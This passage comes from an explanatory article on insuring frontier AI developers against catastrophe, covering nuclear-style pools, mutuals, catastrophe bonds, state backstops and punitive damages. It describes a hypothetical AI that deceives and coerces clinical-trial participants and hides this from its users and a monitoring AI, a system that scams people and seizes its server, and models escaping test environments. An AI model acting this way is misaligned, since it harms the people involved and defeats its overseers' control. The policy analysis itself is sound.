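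Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic considers a catastrophe likely. It is better evidence about what insurance is available, because Anthropic has presumably tried to buy some.

### The retreat as a brake on adoption

Allen's CSIS paper, published in September 2026, treats the shortage of cover mainly as a threat to American businesses that want to use AI. Allen argues that for many companies, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. In 2012 the United States and its allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their insurance, without which the ships couldn't unload at most major ports. Allen fears that insurers are now doing something similar to AI without anyone having decided they should,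 while China's government is telling its insurers to support the technology.

The tanker example worked because ports demanded proof of insurance. Business customers often demand it from their suppliers too, so exclusions could well stop a small company from selling an AI service. But nobody requires frontier developers to prove they have cover for catastrophes. OpenAI has kept building more capable models even though its reported cover is $300 million and the claims against it run into the billions. Insurers' retreat therefore puts most pressure on companies that use AI, and very little on the companies whose models could do the most harm. A mandate would require developers to prove they have cover, much as ports required it of tanker owners.

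Allen's first proposal is a national incident database much like the one Trout and colleagues recommend, with some protection from enforcement for companies that report routine failures. He thinks AI incidents are safer to share than software vulnerabilities, because an attacker learns little from hearing that a model invented a medical code. That is true of ordinary mistakes but less true of a method for getting past a model's safeguards, which is the kind of incident an insurer of catastrophes would most want to know about.

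Allen would also have the association of state insurance regulators convene a working group to recommend how broad AI exclusions should be and identify which losses businesses can no longer insure. The group would set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's required its insurers to do for cyber attacks from 2019. Allen accepts that a deadline would produce some new exclusions, but customers would at least know what cover they lacked and could look for it elsewhere.

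The third proposal is that Congress prepare federal support for losses too large and too closely linked for private insurers to cover, but wait for better data before putting it into effect. The fourth is that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards, so that insurers could rely on the results. A 2026 Connecticut law allows up to five such organisations from July 2027. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, paid for Allen's research.

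Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, as banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that a state would license the inspectors and, under the Connecticut and Ohio plans, forbid their staff to work for the companies they inspect or own shares in them. But the rating agencies' main conflict of interest came from fees, and an inspector with no shares in a developer can still lose that developer's business by being strict. Allen's better reply is that an insurer using the inspector's report would still have its own money at stake, though this helps only if the developer has to buy insurance.

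The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies were already paying some claims and a specialist market would grow as it had for cyber attacks. They may well be right about ordinary business losses. But a market with the same exclusions as cyber insurance could leave catastrophes uninsured even if it covered small businesses well.

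### Whether a refusal is evidence of danger

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* that a cyber insurance chief at Liberty called the warning "a signal". Its meaning depends on why insurers hold back. An insurer that knows a developer is dangerous can quote a high price. If the chance of a $2 billion loss were 20% a year, the premium would have to be at least $400 million. The developer might decline, but it would have learned how large the insurer thought its risk was, which it can't learn from an insurer that refuses to quote.

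Insurers may refuse to sell cover even if most of their customers are safe. Suppose half of all developers have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $2 billion loss and the other half have a 5% chance. Each developer knows which kind it is, but the insurer doesn't. Fair premiums would be $2 million for the safe developers and $100 million for the dangerous ones. If the insurer charges everyone the average, $51 million, the safe developers have little reason to buy, and the insurer loses money on the dangerous ones that remain. So it charges $100 million or leaves the market, and the safe developers can't get cover at a price that reflects their risk.

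A mandate would keep the safe developers in the market, and the insurer could break even at $51 million. But the safe developers would subsidise the dangerous ones until the insurer could tell them apart.

Insurers seem to be retreating in large part because they know too little about AI systems. Exclusions like W. R. Berkley's apply equally to a spam filter and an autonomous agent, so they can't reflect a judgement about either. Insurers are more willing to cover systems they can examine. Munich Re, for example, insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted by CSIS, concluded that limited access to the newest models and outdated public tests left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

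Insurers also have some evidence of hazard. US lawsuits over generative AI increased more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, so an insurer that expects more claims is probably right. On July 10, 2026, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, eleven days before OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The timing suggests that insurers saw agents as a likely source of claims before the best-known incident became public. But most of this evidence concerns claims of a familiar size, and an insurer can learn very little from copyright suits about the chance that a model will help someone shut down a power grid.

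Why insurers refuse to cover a developer depends partly on how much cover it wants. Insurers already sell airlines policies in the low billions, so if they won't sell a developer $2 billion of cover, it is probably because they can't judge the risk or think it is high. Better inspections and incident data could change their minds. But they would refuse even the safest developer $200 billion of cover, because it would put nearly a fifth of US insurers' surplus at risk on one company.

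One way for insurers to learn more about their exposure would be to adapt the yearly data call of the US terrorism insurance programme, as AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends. The data call combines a kind of war-gaming with underwriting. Insurers could use it to estimate what they would owe if a particular model failed or helped an attacker, and to find out how many of their policies depended on that model. An insurer's refusal to cover a developer would be more informative after such an exercise, especially if the insurer had agreed to cover four others.

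## Pools, bonds and state cover for larger losses

A $2 billion policy would cover 2% of a $100 billion disaster, and the most insurance any one company could assemble would cover about a fifth. Several proposals would raise the rest from other developers, the wider insurance industry, investors or taxpayers. Whoever provides that money also gains a reason to care how safe the developer is.

### The Price-Anderson Act

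In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who pays when a nuclear power plant harms the public. Plant owners must buy as much liability insurance as is available on the market, currently $500 million per site. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells this insurance, sets the $500 million as a total for the site's lifetime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025.

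If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of every large reactor in the country share the excess. They pay nothing for this second layer until an accident happens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), they can owe at most about $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a surcharge. With 95 reactors taking part, the two layers together provide about $16.3 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond the cap, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

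If an accident did $10 billion of damage, the plant's own policy would pay the first $500 million, leaving $100 million to collect for each of the 95 reactors. The Act limits these payments to $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting it all would take more than four years.

The formula in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, divides the excess in proportion to the maximum charge for each reactor. That maximum is the same for all large reactors, so the owner who caused the accident pays the same $100 million per reactor as every other owner of a large reactor. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of such an accident, an owner who halves the chance at one reactor reduces its own expected payments by only $5,000 a year and those for the other 94 reactors by a total of $470,000.

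No owner would therefore gain much by inspecting a single plant, but all would gain from a body that made every plant safer. In a Substack essay, Reddy argues that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations emerged partly because owners realised that someone else's negligence could cost them money. The institute has power over utilities, and Trout recounts how it got one chief executive removed by telling the company's board and the federal regulator about warnings he had ignored.

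The second layer was probably not the owners' main motive for regulating themselves. Even if every plant halved its risk, the owners in the example would save only $475,000 a year per reactor. They had far more to lose if another accident like Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power. Trout himself lists fragile public trust and the threat of regulation among the reasons that self-regulation worked. It is also unknown whether owners would pay, because no accident has yet come close to exceeding the first layer. Three Mile Island, the most expensive so far, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

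Critics of the Act call the cap a subsidy, because it lets owners avoid the cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar release from three US reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, leaving Congress to deal with the rest. Supporters reply that victims can count on compensation up to the cap, and that companies would not have built reactors without that limit.

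A cap weakens incentives less if it is higher than the owner could pay anyway. Trout used this argument to defend his proposed cap for AI developers. But a cap of $200 billion, about the highest he thought worthwhile, could remove most of what the $1.75 trillion developer in the earlier example stands to lose in court.

An AI version would also have far fewer members. Five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to raise the $15 billion that 95 reactors provide. Each would then bear a fifth of the excess loss from its own accident, compared with about 1% for a reactor, so sharing losses would do less to weaken its incentive to prevent accidents.

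In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme events. The pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe. These are the losses ordinary insurers are most willing to cover, so a pool seems more useful above the limit of private insurance, where Price-Anderson puts it.

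### A mutual owned by AI developers

A mutual is an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire mutual, the Philadelphia Contributionship, in 1752. Trout and colleagues credit it with encouraging people to build in brick and with improving the city's firefighting equipment. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout explains that a fireproof house also protects the houses next door, but its owner gets no money for that. An insurer that covers the whole street saves on everyone's claims, so it might promote fire safety when householders wouldn't.

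In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose a mutual for frontier AI developers. All three work for AIUC, which could win business from such a scheme. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to do this, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong.

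The members would pay for the mutual, and its staff would set each member's contribution. Suppose five developers that have $50 billion each contribute $4 billion apiece, and the mutual promises to pay up to $20 billion for any one disaster. If one developer causes $100 billion of harm, its victims can collect $20 billion from the mutual and the developer's remaining $46 billion. Without the mutual, they could have collected only $50 billion. The additional $16 billion comes from the developer's four rivals.

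For smaller losses, the mutual could make its members less careful. A developer that did $10 billion of harm could afford to pay for all of it, but if the mutual pays and the members share the cost equally, that developer bears only $2 billion. To restore its incentive to be careful, the mutual would have to make it pay the first part of any loss it causes, or charge it more in advance if its work is riskier.

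A mutual has some advantages in setting those charges. Its members know the technology better than any outside insurer, and if they set contributions too low, they have to make up the difference. But they don't pay for harm beyond what the mutual has promised to cover, so they have little financial reason to prevent it.

The nuclear industry is again the most encouraging precedent. The mutual Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited insures the plants themselves against accidents and requires its members to belong to the institute that inspects them. Trout notes that scholars disagree less about whether mutuals improve safety than about whether commercial insurers do.

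However, nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer from Ohio who inspected a plant in Georgia was not inspecting a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and an honest account of an incident might reveal how an unreleased model works. Independent staff could keep such details confidential, but the mutual would then lose some of the benefit of review by peers. The larger members might also vote for standards that a smaller competitor couldn't afford.

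Trout doubts that developers would form a mutual without legal pressure. He prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few large developers for catastrophes. As the only insurer, it would not lose business to competitors offering lighter inspections, and it would keep the full benefit of any research that reduced its members' claims.

### Making insurers share the risk

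Lawmakers could also compel ordinary insurers to sell the cover together. In a joint underwriting association, every insurer licensed to sell certain kinds of policy in a state must help cover customers whom the market has turned away. The insurers usually share the losses in proportion to their business in the state. Several US states set up such associations in the 1970s, when doctors were struggling to buy malpractice insurance.

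American Nuclear Insurers shares losses in a similar way, but its members joined voluntarily. Trout expects that insurers would also have to pool money to cover AI catastrophes. Compulsory membership would matter if too few wanted to join. If a national association could call on 1% of US property and casualty insurers' $1.1 trillion surplus, it could promise $11 billion. An insurer with a 5% share would pay $500 million towards a $10 billion loss. That would be a large expense, but it probably wouldn't bankrupt the insurer.

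The main weakness of a compulsory association is that its premiums may be too low. Its members can't refuse a customer when they think the premium is inadequate, as other insurers can. State officials usually oversee the rates, and customers have a strong incentive to lobby for low ones. If officials set the premium at half the expected claims, insurers would try to recover the difference from their other customers, so drivers and homeowners would subsidise AI developers. The association would also need its own inspectors, because an insurer that bears 5% of the losses would get only 5% of the benefit from inspecting a developer itself.

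### Making rivals pay what one developer cannot

When an insurance company fails, state guaranty associations charge the surviving insurers to pay its customers' claims. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes treating AI developers the same way. If one caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would owe the rest. Friedman hopes this would make them monitor each other and agree on safety standards.

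The incentives depend on when the other developers start to pay. The table below assumes five developers with $50 billion each. One of them has a 1% chance each year of causing $150 billion of harm, and a precaution would halve that chance. The last two columns show how much the precaution would reduce expected payments each year.

| When the others help to pay | Responsible developer pays | Each of the others pays | Responsible developer saves | Each of the others saves |
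|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $50 billion | – | $250 million | – |
| Once it has paid all it can | $50 billion | $25 billion | $250 million | $125 million |
| Once it has paid $20 billion | $20 billion | $32.5 billion | $100 million | $162.5 million |
| From the start, in equal shares | $30 billion | $30 billion | $150 million | $150 million |

The second row shows Friedman's simplest version, in which the responsible developer must exhaust its own money first. The precaution saves that developer only $250 million, the same as with no sharing. If the precaution costs $400 million a year, the developer won't pay for it alone, even though it prevents $750 million of expected harm. But the other four developers would now save $500 million between them, so they could contribute $40 million each and all five would come out ahead.

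The other four developers face a free-rider problem, because each would prefer the other three to pay. With only five developers, an agreement seems possible, because any three of the four would still gain if they covered the whole $160 million. An agreement would be much harder to reach among 95 companies, each with about 1% of the benefit.

Reaching the agreement would be easier than checking that a rival has kept it. A developer can't easily tell from outside whether a competitor tested a model for three months or only said it had. Developers might find it easier to share tools that make AI systems behave as intended, since a tool costs little to copy and each company that adopts it lowers the others' expected bills. Friedman thinks antitrust law would probably allow this kind of cooperation, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

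Friedman would make riskier companies pay a larger share of a rival's damages. He suggests estimating risk from computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but like a tax on oil tankers based on their cargo, they don't reward safety precautions. A developer that doubled its spending on safety would still owe the same amount, although it would owe less if it lost customers.

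He also worries that forcing a developer into bankruptcy could be dangerous if a less scrupulous company bought its technology or hired its staff. The others could instead start paying earlier, as in the third row of the table, but that cuts the responsible developer's saving from $250 million to $100 million. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans, which would restore some of the incentive if the developer survived to repay them.

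The largest problem may be that developers would lose value at the same time. If governments reacted to a catastrophe by restricting all frontier models, the other four might no longer have $25 billion each when payment was due. Spreading the payments over several years, as Price-Anderson does, would help them survive but would make victims wait. Companies might also shield their assets in advance by moving their AI work into subsidiaries that own little.

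Shared liability doesn't set a price in advance, so each developer would have to guess how dangerous its rivals were. Friedman thinks developers might form a mutual to insure themselves against one another, and its contributions would provide the missing price. He acknowledges that none of this would work if courts rarely held developers liable.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to hedge funds and other investors. Reti and Weil propose similar bonds for AI risks in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

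A developer would set up a separate legal entity to issue the bond. Investors might pay $100 million into it, and the entity would keep this money, the collateral, in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a catastrophic event named in the contract, called the trigger, happened before the bond ended, some or all of the collateral would go towards the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get their $100 million back. Victims wouldn't depend on an insurer's ability to pay, because the money would already be set aside.

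Reti and Weil calculate the coupon by adding a reward for risk to the expected loss. They guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year, and would want a further 8% to 12%, four to six times the expected loss, because the risk is new and hard to model. The coupon would then be 10% to 14%. They suggest that five large developers could each afford about $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. That would pay a 14% coupon on about $357 million of collateral or a 10% coupon on $500 million, hence their estimate of $350 million to $500 million.

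Split equally across the industry, that would come to between $70 million and $100 million per developer, less than OpenAI's reported $300 million of existing cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, particularly if governments made the bonds compulsory. At the same rates, that much cover would cost developers between $300 million and $700 million a year, and would still pay for at most 4% of the damage done by Hurricane Katrina.

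Reti and Weil would reward safety by splitting the coupon into a base rate and a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index. The index would rate each developer's safety practices, much as credit agencies rate borrowers, using work by testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. If a good rating halved the coupon, a developer paying $10 million a year would save $5 million. That would pay for some extra testing, but it is too little to make a developer delay a major model.

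The surcharge would also depend on the quality of the index. Reti and Weil suggest that an industry consortium or a standards authority could compile it. A consortium would have the conflict of interest that Weil criticises elsewhere, because developers would help decide how they were rated. Investors could correct for a lenient index by demanding a higher coupon, provided they understood the technology well enough to notice.

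Choosing a trigger means trading speed against accuracy. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. A parametric trigger depends on something quick to measure, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, but it can pay when nobody has been hurt or fail to pay when many people have. For instance, incidents in 2026 that did no reported damage could have met a trigger based on a model escaping from its test environment.

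Reti and Weil also consider a trigger based on AI losses across the whole industry. This would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but a developer would gain less by being careful if a rival's accident could use up the same bond. They favour combining triggers, so that the money goes into escrow after a measurable failure and a court later decides who receives it.

AI bonds would be harder to sell than hurricane bonds because their losses would coincide with losses on investors' other holdings. A hurricane has little effect on global share prices, so a pension fund can hold a hurricane bond to spread its risks. An AI catastrophe would probably cause a sharp fall in AI shares, which many investors already own in large amounts.

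Reti and Weil think some investors would protect themselves by betting against technology shares. A fund with $100 million in the bond could bet against $250 million of AI shares. If a catastrophe wiped out the bond and the shares fell by 40%, the bet would make $100 million and cover the loss. But if there was no catastrophe and the shares rose by 40%, the fund would lose $100 million on the bet and earn a coupon of $10 million to $14 million. Options could limit that loss, but the fund would have to pay for them every year and would pass the cost on to developers through a higher coupon.

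If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take it as a sign that AI was more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors disliked the link with AI shares or couldn't understand the contract.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Private investors, insurers and developers together could not pay for a disaster costing many trillions of dollars. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against such disasters and charge them for the cover. Trout argues that the state already carries this risk, because no government can credibly promise to leave victims without help or let a vital industry collapse. The state currently charges developers nothing for this protection.

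Trout's scheme would cover every developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and charge each a fee per training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including some who worked for the developers, would estimate how likely each disaster was. If the agency put the harm from a disaster at $1 trillion and the experts put its probability at 0.1%, the fee for that disaster would be $1 billion.

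The experts would have to answer honestly, but nobody can check their answers against a disaster that hasn't happened. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a certain kind of model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year, and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. If the experts predict on average that 25% will say yes, and 40% do, those who said yes get a bonus.

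This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately thinks the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than others realise, so stating it gives them the best chance of a bonus. The method relies on each expert believing that most of the others will be honest too.

Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, punishing collusion and ensuring that most experts are independent. But a developer whose answers affected only its rivals' fees would have a reason to exaggerate, since higher fees would slow them down.

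Trout would spend the revenue on safety research, using a system called quadratic financing. Developers would give money to the projects they liked, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. A project's total funding would be calculated by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If four developers gave a project $1 million each, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government, but if one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. The system is meant to fund research that helps the whole industry and that no single developer would pay for.

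Developers would pay the scheme's fee before training a model, so the fee could discourage them from risking disasters after which no court could collect damages. Human extinction is one such disaster, and Trout accepts that not even a government could compensate people for it. None of the pools or bonds could discourage these risks in the same way, because they would charge only for the money they expected to pay out.

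The fee also depends on a public estimate of risk, which private insurance was supposed to make unnecessary. Trout himself says one could see the fee as a Pigouvian tax. Officials would choose which disasters to ask about, estimate the damage and write the questions. If they left out a disaster, developers would pay nothing for the danger of causing it. If they estimated the damage at $5 trillion rather than $1 trillion, the fee would be five times as high.

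The survey would spare officials from estimating the probability, which is probably the hardest part. But insurers have a reason to estimate carefully because their own money is at stake, although this incentive is weak for very rare disasters. The survey can't replace that incentive, because an expert who underestimates the risk gets the same bonus whether or not the disaster happens.

Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. On its own, that would not reward a developer for taking more care with a model of the same size. Price-Anderson once had a similar problem. The government charged plant owners for its protection at a fixed rate per unit of a reactor's maximum power, so they could reduce the fee only by building a smaller reactor. To reward care, Trout's experts would have to judge each developer separately, which would require access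 to confidential information about its models and safeguards.

Trout also wants the scheme to expire, or to shift more of the risk to developers as they become able to bear it. The nuclear record offers some support for such a shift. In 1957 private insurers covered only $60 million per accident, and the federal government promised to pay the next $500 million. Payments by reactor owners later replaced that promise for large reactors. But the Act's expiry dates have not ended its liability cap, because Congress has extended the Act five times, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years.

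### A backstop with no premium

The US terrorism insurance programme charges nothing in advance. Congress created it in 2002, after insurers had begun to exclude terrorism. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government pays part of their claims after a large attack. Each insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its relevant premiums for the previous year. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion. It can recover some of the money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies.

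An insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums and $1.2 billion of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million in all. The government would pay the other $800 million. The insurer's premiums would need to cover only a third of the loss, so a customer that made such a loss less likely could get only a third of the discount that the full loss would justify.

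This matters less for terrorism than it would for AI. The owner of an office building can hire guards, but has little influence over whether terrorists attack the city. A frontier developer decides how to train its model, who gets access and when to release it. The developer would have much less reason to make those decisions carefully if the government covered two thirds of its largest losses for free.

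The stronger argument for a free backstop is that it prevents an insurance crisis from making a disaster worse. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe that did about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers withdrew their cover. They point out that construction projects froze and airlines stopped flying when terrorism cover disappeared after September 11. A government could prevent such a withdrawal by agreeing in advance to support insurers, and it could still charge the developers whose models created the risk.

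Setting such a charge would require estimates of both how much a disaster would cost and how likely it was. The terrorism programme's yearly data call already collects the first kind of estimate by asking insurers what an imagined attack would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, as AI Frontiers describes it, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centres in Virginia. Insurers can look up which of those buildings they cover and add up their losses. Estimating the likelihood of the attack would be much harder, and the programme doesn't need to do so because it charges no premium.

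## Punitive damages for risks that cannot be insured

Insurance premiums can't reflect harms after which no court could collect damages, such as human extinction. In 2024, Gabriel Weil proposed collecting the money earlier through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to punish or deter. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for that risk.

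Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its users and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants very ill, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

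This system revealed its misalignment while pursuing a narrow goal. A more patient system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage, and the people who deployed this one probably couldn't have been confident which kind it was.

In the 1990s, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made the economic argument that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes paying. If only one victim in four sues, the court should award four times the harm. Weil applies the same idea to AI harms after which nobody can sue.

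### The formula

Weil's follow-up post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff should receive:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, estimated as of the decision to train or deploy the system. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensation, and *CT* is the total compensable harm the developer could have expected to cause.

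*EP* measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a precaution that halves the expected injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If it reduces that risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

Suppose *N* is $1 billion and a system does equal harm to two patients. It lies to the first, and *EP* is 1 because preventing such lies would reduce the risk of catastrophe in proportion. It gives the second the wrong dose because of an arithmetic mistake, and *EP* is 0.2. The average *EP* is 0.6, so the first patient receives $833 million and the second $167 million.

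The two awards add up to $1 billion because the formula divides by the average. They would do so even if the two values were 0.02 and 0.004, and neither injury had much to do with catastrophe. Weil wrote in a forum reply that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm also reduced the larger risk. The formula doesn't impose that condition, so courts would need a separate rule to decide which cases qualify.

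When there is only one kind of smaller harm, the last part of the formula equals 1 and can be ignored. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of compensable harm and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe valued at $10 trillion. The expected uninsurable harm is $1 billion, so the developer should expect to pay that amount. But a case in which to charge it will arise only one time in ten, so the award has to be $10 billion, or 100 times the compensation. The formula gives the same answer, because *CT* is $10 million (10% of $100 million) and *CP* is $100 million, so *N* is multiplied by ten.

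Weil's post defines *CT* as expected harm but then suggests, inconsistently, that courts could measure it by adding up the harm the system has actually done. In the example, that would make *CT* $100 million and the award only $1 billion. The developer would expect to pay a tenth of that, or $100 million, for a risk that costs everyone else $1 billion. Similarly, $2 billion is the right award in the clinical trial only if a harm of that kind was certain to reach court. If the chance was 10%, the award should have been $20 billion.

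The right award could greatly change a developer's choices. Suppose a $200 million precaution would halve the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe. Without punitive damages, a developer with $50 billion in assets saves only $2.5 million in expected liability by taking the precaution, because it can't lose more than it has. With punitive damages, the precaution reduces the award from $10 billion to $5 billion and the developer's expected payment by $500 million, so the developer takes the precaution.

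### When the developer cannot pay the award

A developer with $50 billion could pay a $10 billion award, but a start-up with $2 billion could not. After paying $100 million in compensation, the start-up would have $1.9 billion left, so its expected punitive damages would be $190 million instead of $1 billion. The award was meant to solve the judgment-proof problem, but the start-up would be judgment-proof against this smaller liability too.

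The largest harm that punitive damages can deal with depends on how common smaller harms are. Weil calls these smaller harms warning shots, and calculates that if there are 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. He told AXRP in 2024 that insurance policies went up to around $10 billion, which would put the limit at about $10 trillion, the size of the catastrophe in the example. With only ten warning shots per catastrophe, the limit would be about $100 billion.

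In the table, the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe stays at 0.01%, and only the chance of the smaller harm changes. The developer has $50 billion and should expect to pay $1 billion.

| Chance of the smaller harm | Warning shots per catastrophe | Award needed | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | 100 | $100 billion | About $500 million |
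| 0.1% | 10 | $1 trillion | About $50 million |

Punitive damages are harder still to apply to the risk of human extinction. Weil considers a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so the expected harm is $80 billion, without counting future generations. Even if a warning shot were certain to come first, the award would have to be $80 billion, several times what any one company can insure. If the chance of a warning shot were 10%, the award would have to be $800 billion, which only a few companies in the world could pay.

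The point at which harm becomes uninsurable is also unclear. Weil's paper set the threshold at $1 trillion, but he told AXRP that he would start lower and let developers raise it by showing they could buy more cover. If a developer could get a $100 billion policy, ordinary compensation would apply to harms up to that size, and only larger ones would count towards *N*.

### Whether small harms would come first

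Weil expects warning shots from systems that are too short-sighted to hide their actions or not capable enough to succeed. For example, a system might scam people online to gather money and take over its server before anyone shut it down. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, worried about more capable systems that either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that even if one such system gave no warning, a very similar one probably would, so a developer deciding in advance couldn't count on avoiding punitive damages. He conceded that some kinds of failure might have no near misses. If warning shots look unlikely, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies do.

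The 2026 escapes from test environments suggest that warnings do happen, but some of the most informative ones may be the hardest to sue over. A damages suit needs a victim with losses, and the escapes did no reported damage. Even if Hugging Face had spent $1 million cleaning up after OpenAI's models broke in, and a court had decided that the right punitive award was $10 billion, the award would have been 10,000 times the compensation.

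Trout objects that courts may struggle to find smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones. His later work relies on a similar correlation, since he expects preventing lesser catastrophes to also reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that the two are linked. The two positions are compatible because an insurer that makes developers safer against a $2 billion loss can also reduce extinction risk even if nobody has measured the correlation, whereas a court needs that measurement to calculate a punitive award.

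Weil doesn't think many cases would be needed. If a statute announced the rule in advance, developers might try so hard to avoid these awards that no court had to make one. But the threat would deter them only if they believed a case was likely. A developer that put the chance of the smaller harm at 0.1%, when it was really 10%, would treat a $10 billion award as an expected cost of only $10 million.

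### Hiding the symptom

A developer can also avoid the charge by preventing the small harm without making the large one less likely. Weil describes a lab that finds signs of misalignment before release. The lab could wait for better tools or retrain the model. It could also cheaply train away the one failure that testers noticed and leave the underlying problem in place.

Suppose this quick fix costs $5 million and cuts the chance of the smaller harm from 10% to 1% but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If courts based *CT* on the harm actually done, the award would be $1 billion with or without the fix. The fix would therefore cut the developer's expected payment from $100 million to $10 million without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

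If courts used expected harm instead, the award would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion, and the fix would not lower the expected punitive damages of a developer that could pay, as Weil intends. But the developer with $50 billion can't pay $100 billion. Its expected payment falls to about $500 million, so it saves $500 million by spending $5 million. Hiding symptoms is profitable whenever it pushes the award beyond what the developer owns, and a developer that could eliminate the smaller harm would never face an award.

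Weil acknowledges this danger and tries to guard against it with the condition that the best precautions against the smaller harm must also reduce the larger risk. But this condition could backfire, because the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm may well be a quick fix that does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A court applying the condition literally would then award little or no punitive damages, even if the system was extremely dangerous.

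### Putting a number on the catastrophe

Weil suggests estimating *N* one scenario at a time. Testers would estimate the chance that the system was capable of causing a particular catastrophe, and then the chance that it would do so if it could. If those were 10% and 0.1%, the combined chance would be 0.01%, as in the example above. Adding up the expected harm from the scenarios they identify gives a lower bound, because they will have missed some. Other evidence could include the system's tendency to seek power, deceive people or resist being shut down.

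The estimate has to reflect what a reasonable person would have thought when the developer trained or deployed the system, given what the developer knew or should have known. Testers can use the warning shot to choose which scenarios to examine, but they shouldn't raise their probabilities just because it happened. Jurors may find that difficult after weeks of hearing about people the system injured.

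Each side would bring its own experts, and Weil says there may be no single correct figure. If the plaintiffs' expert put the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in 1,000 and the developer's expert put it at one in a million, the award would be $100 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second.

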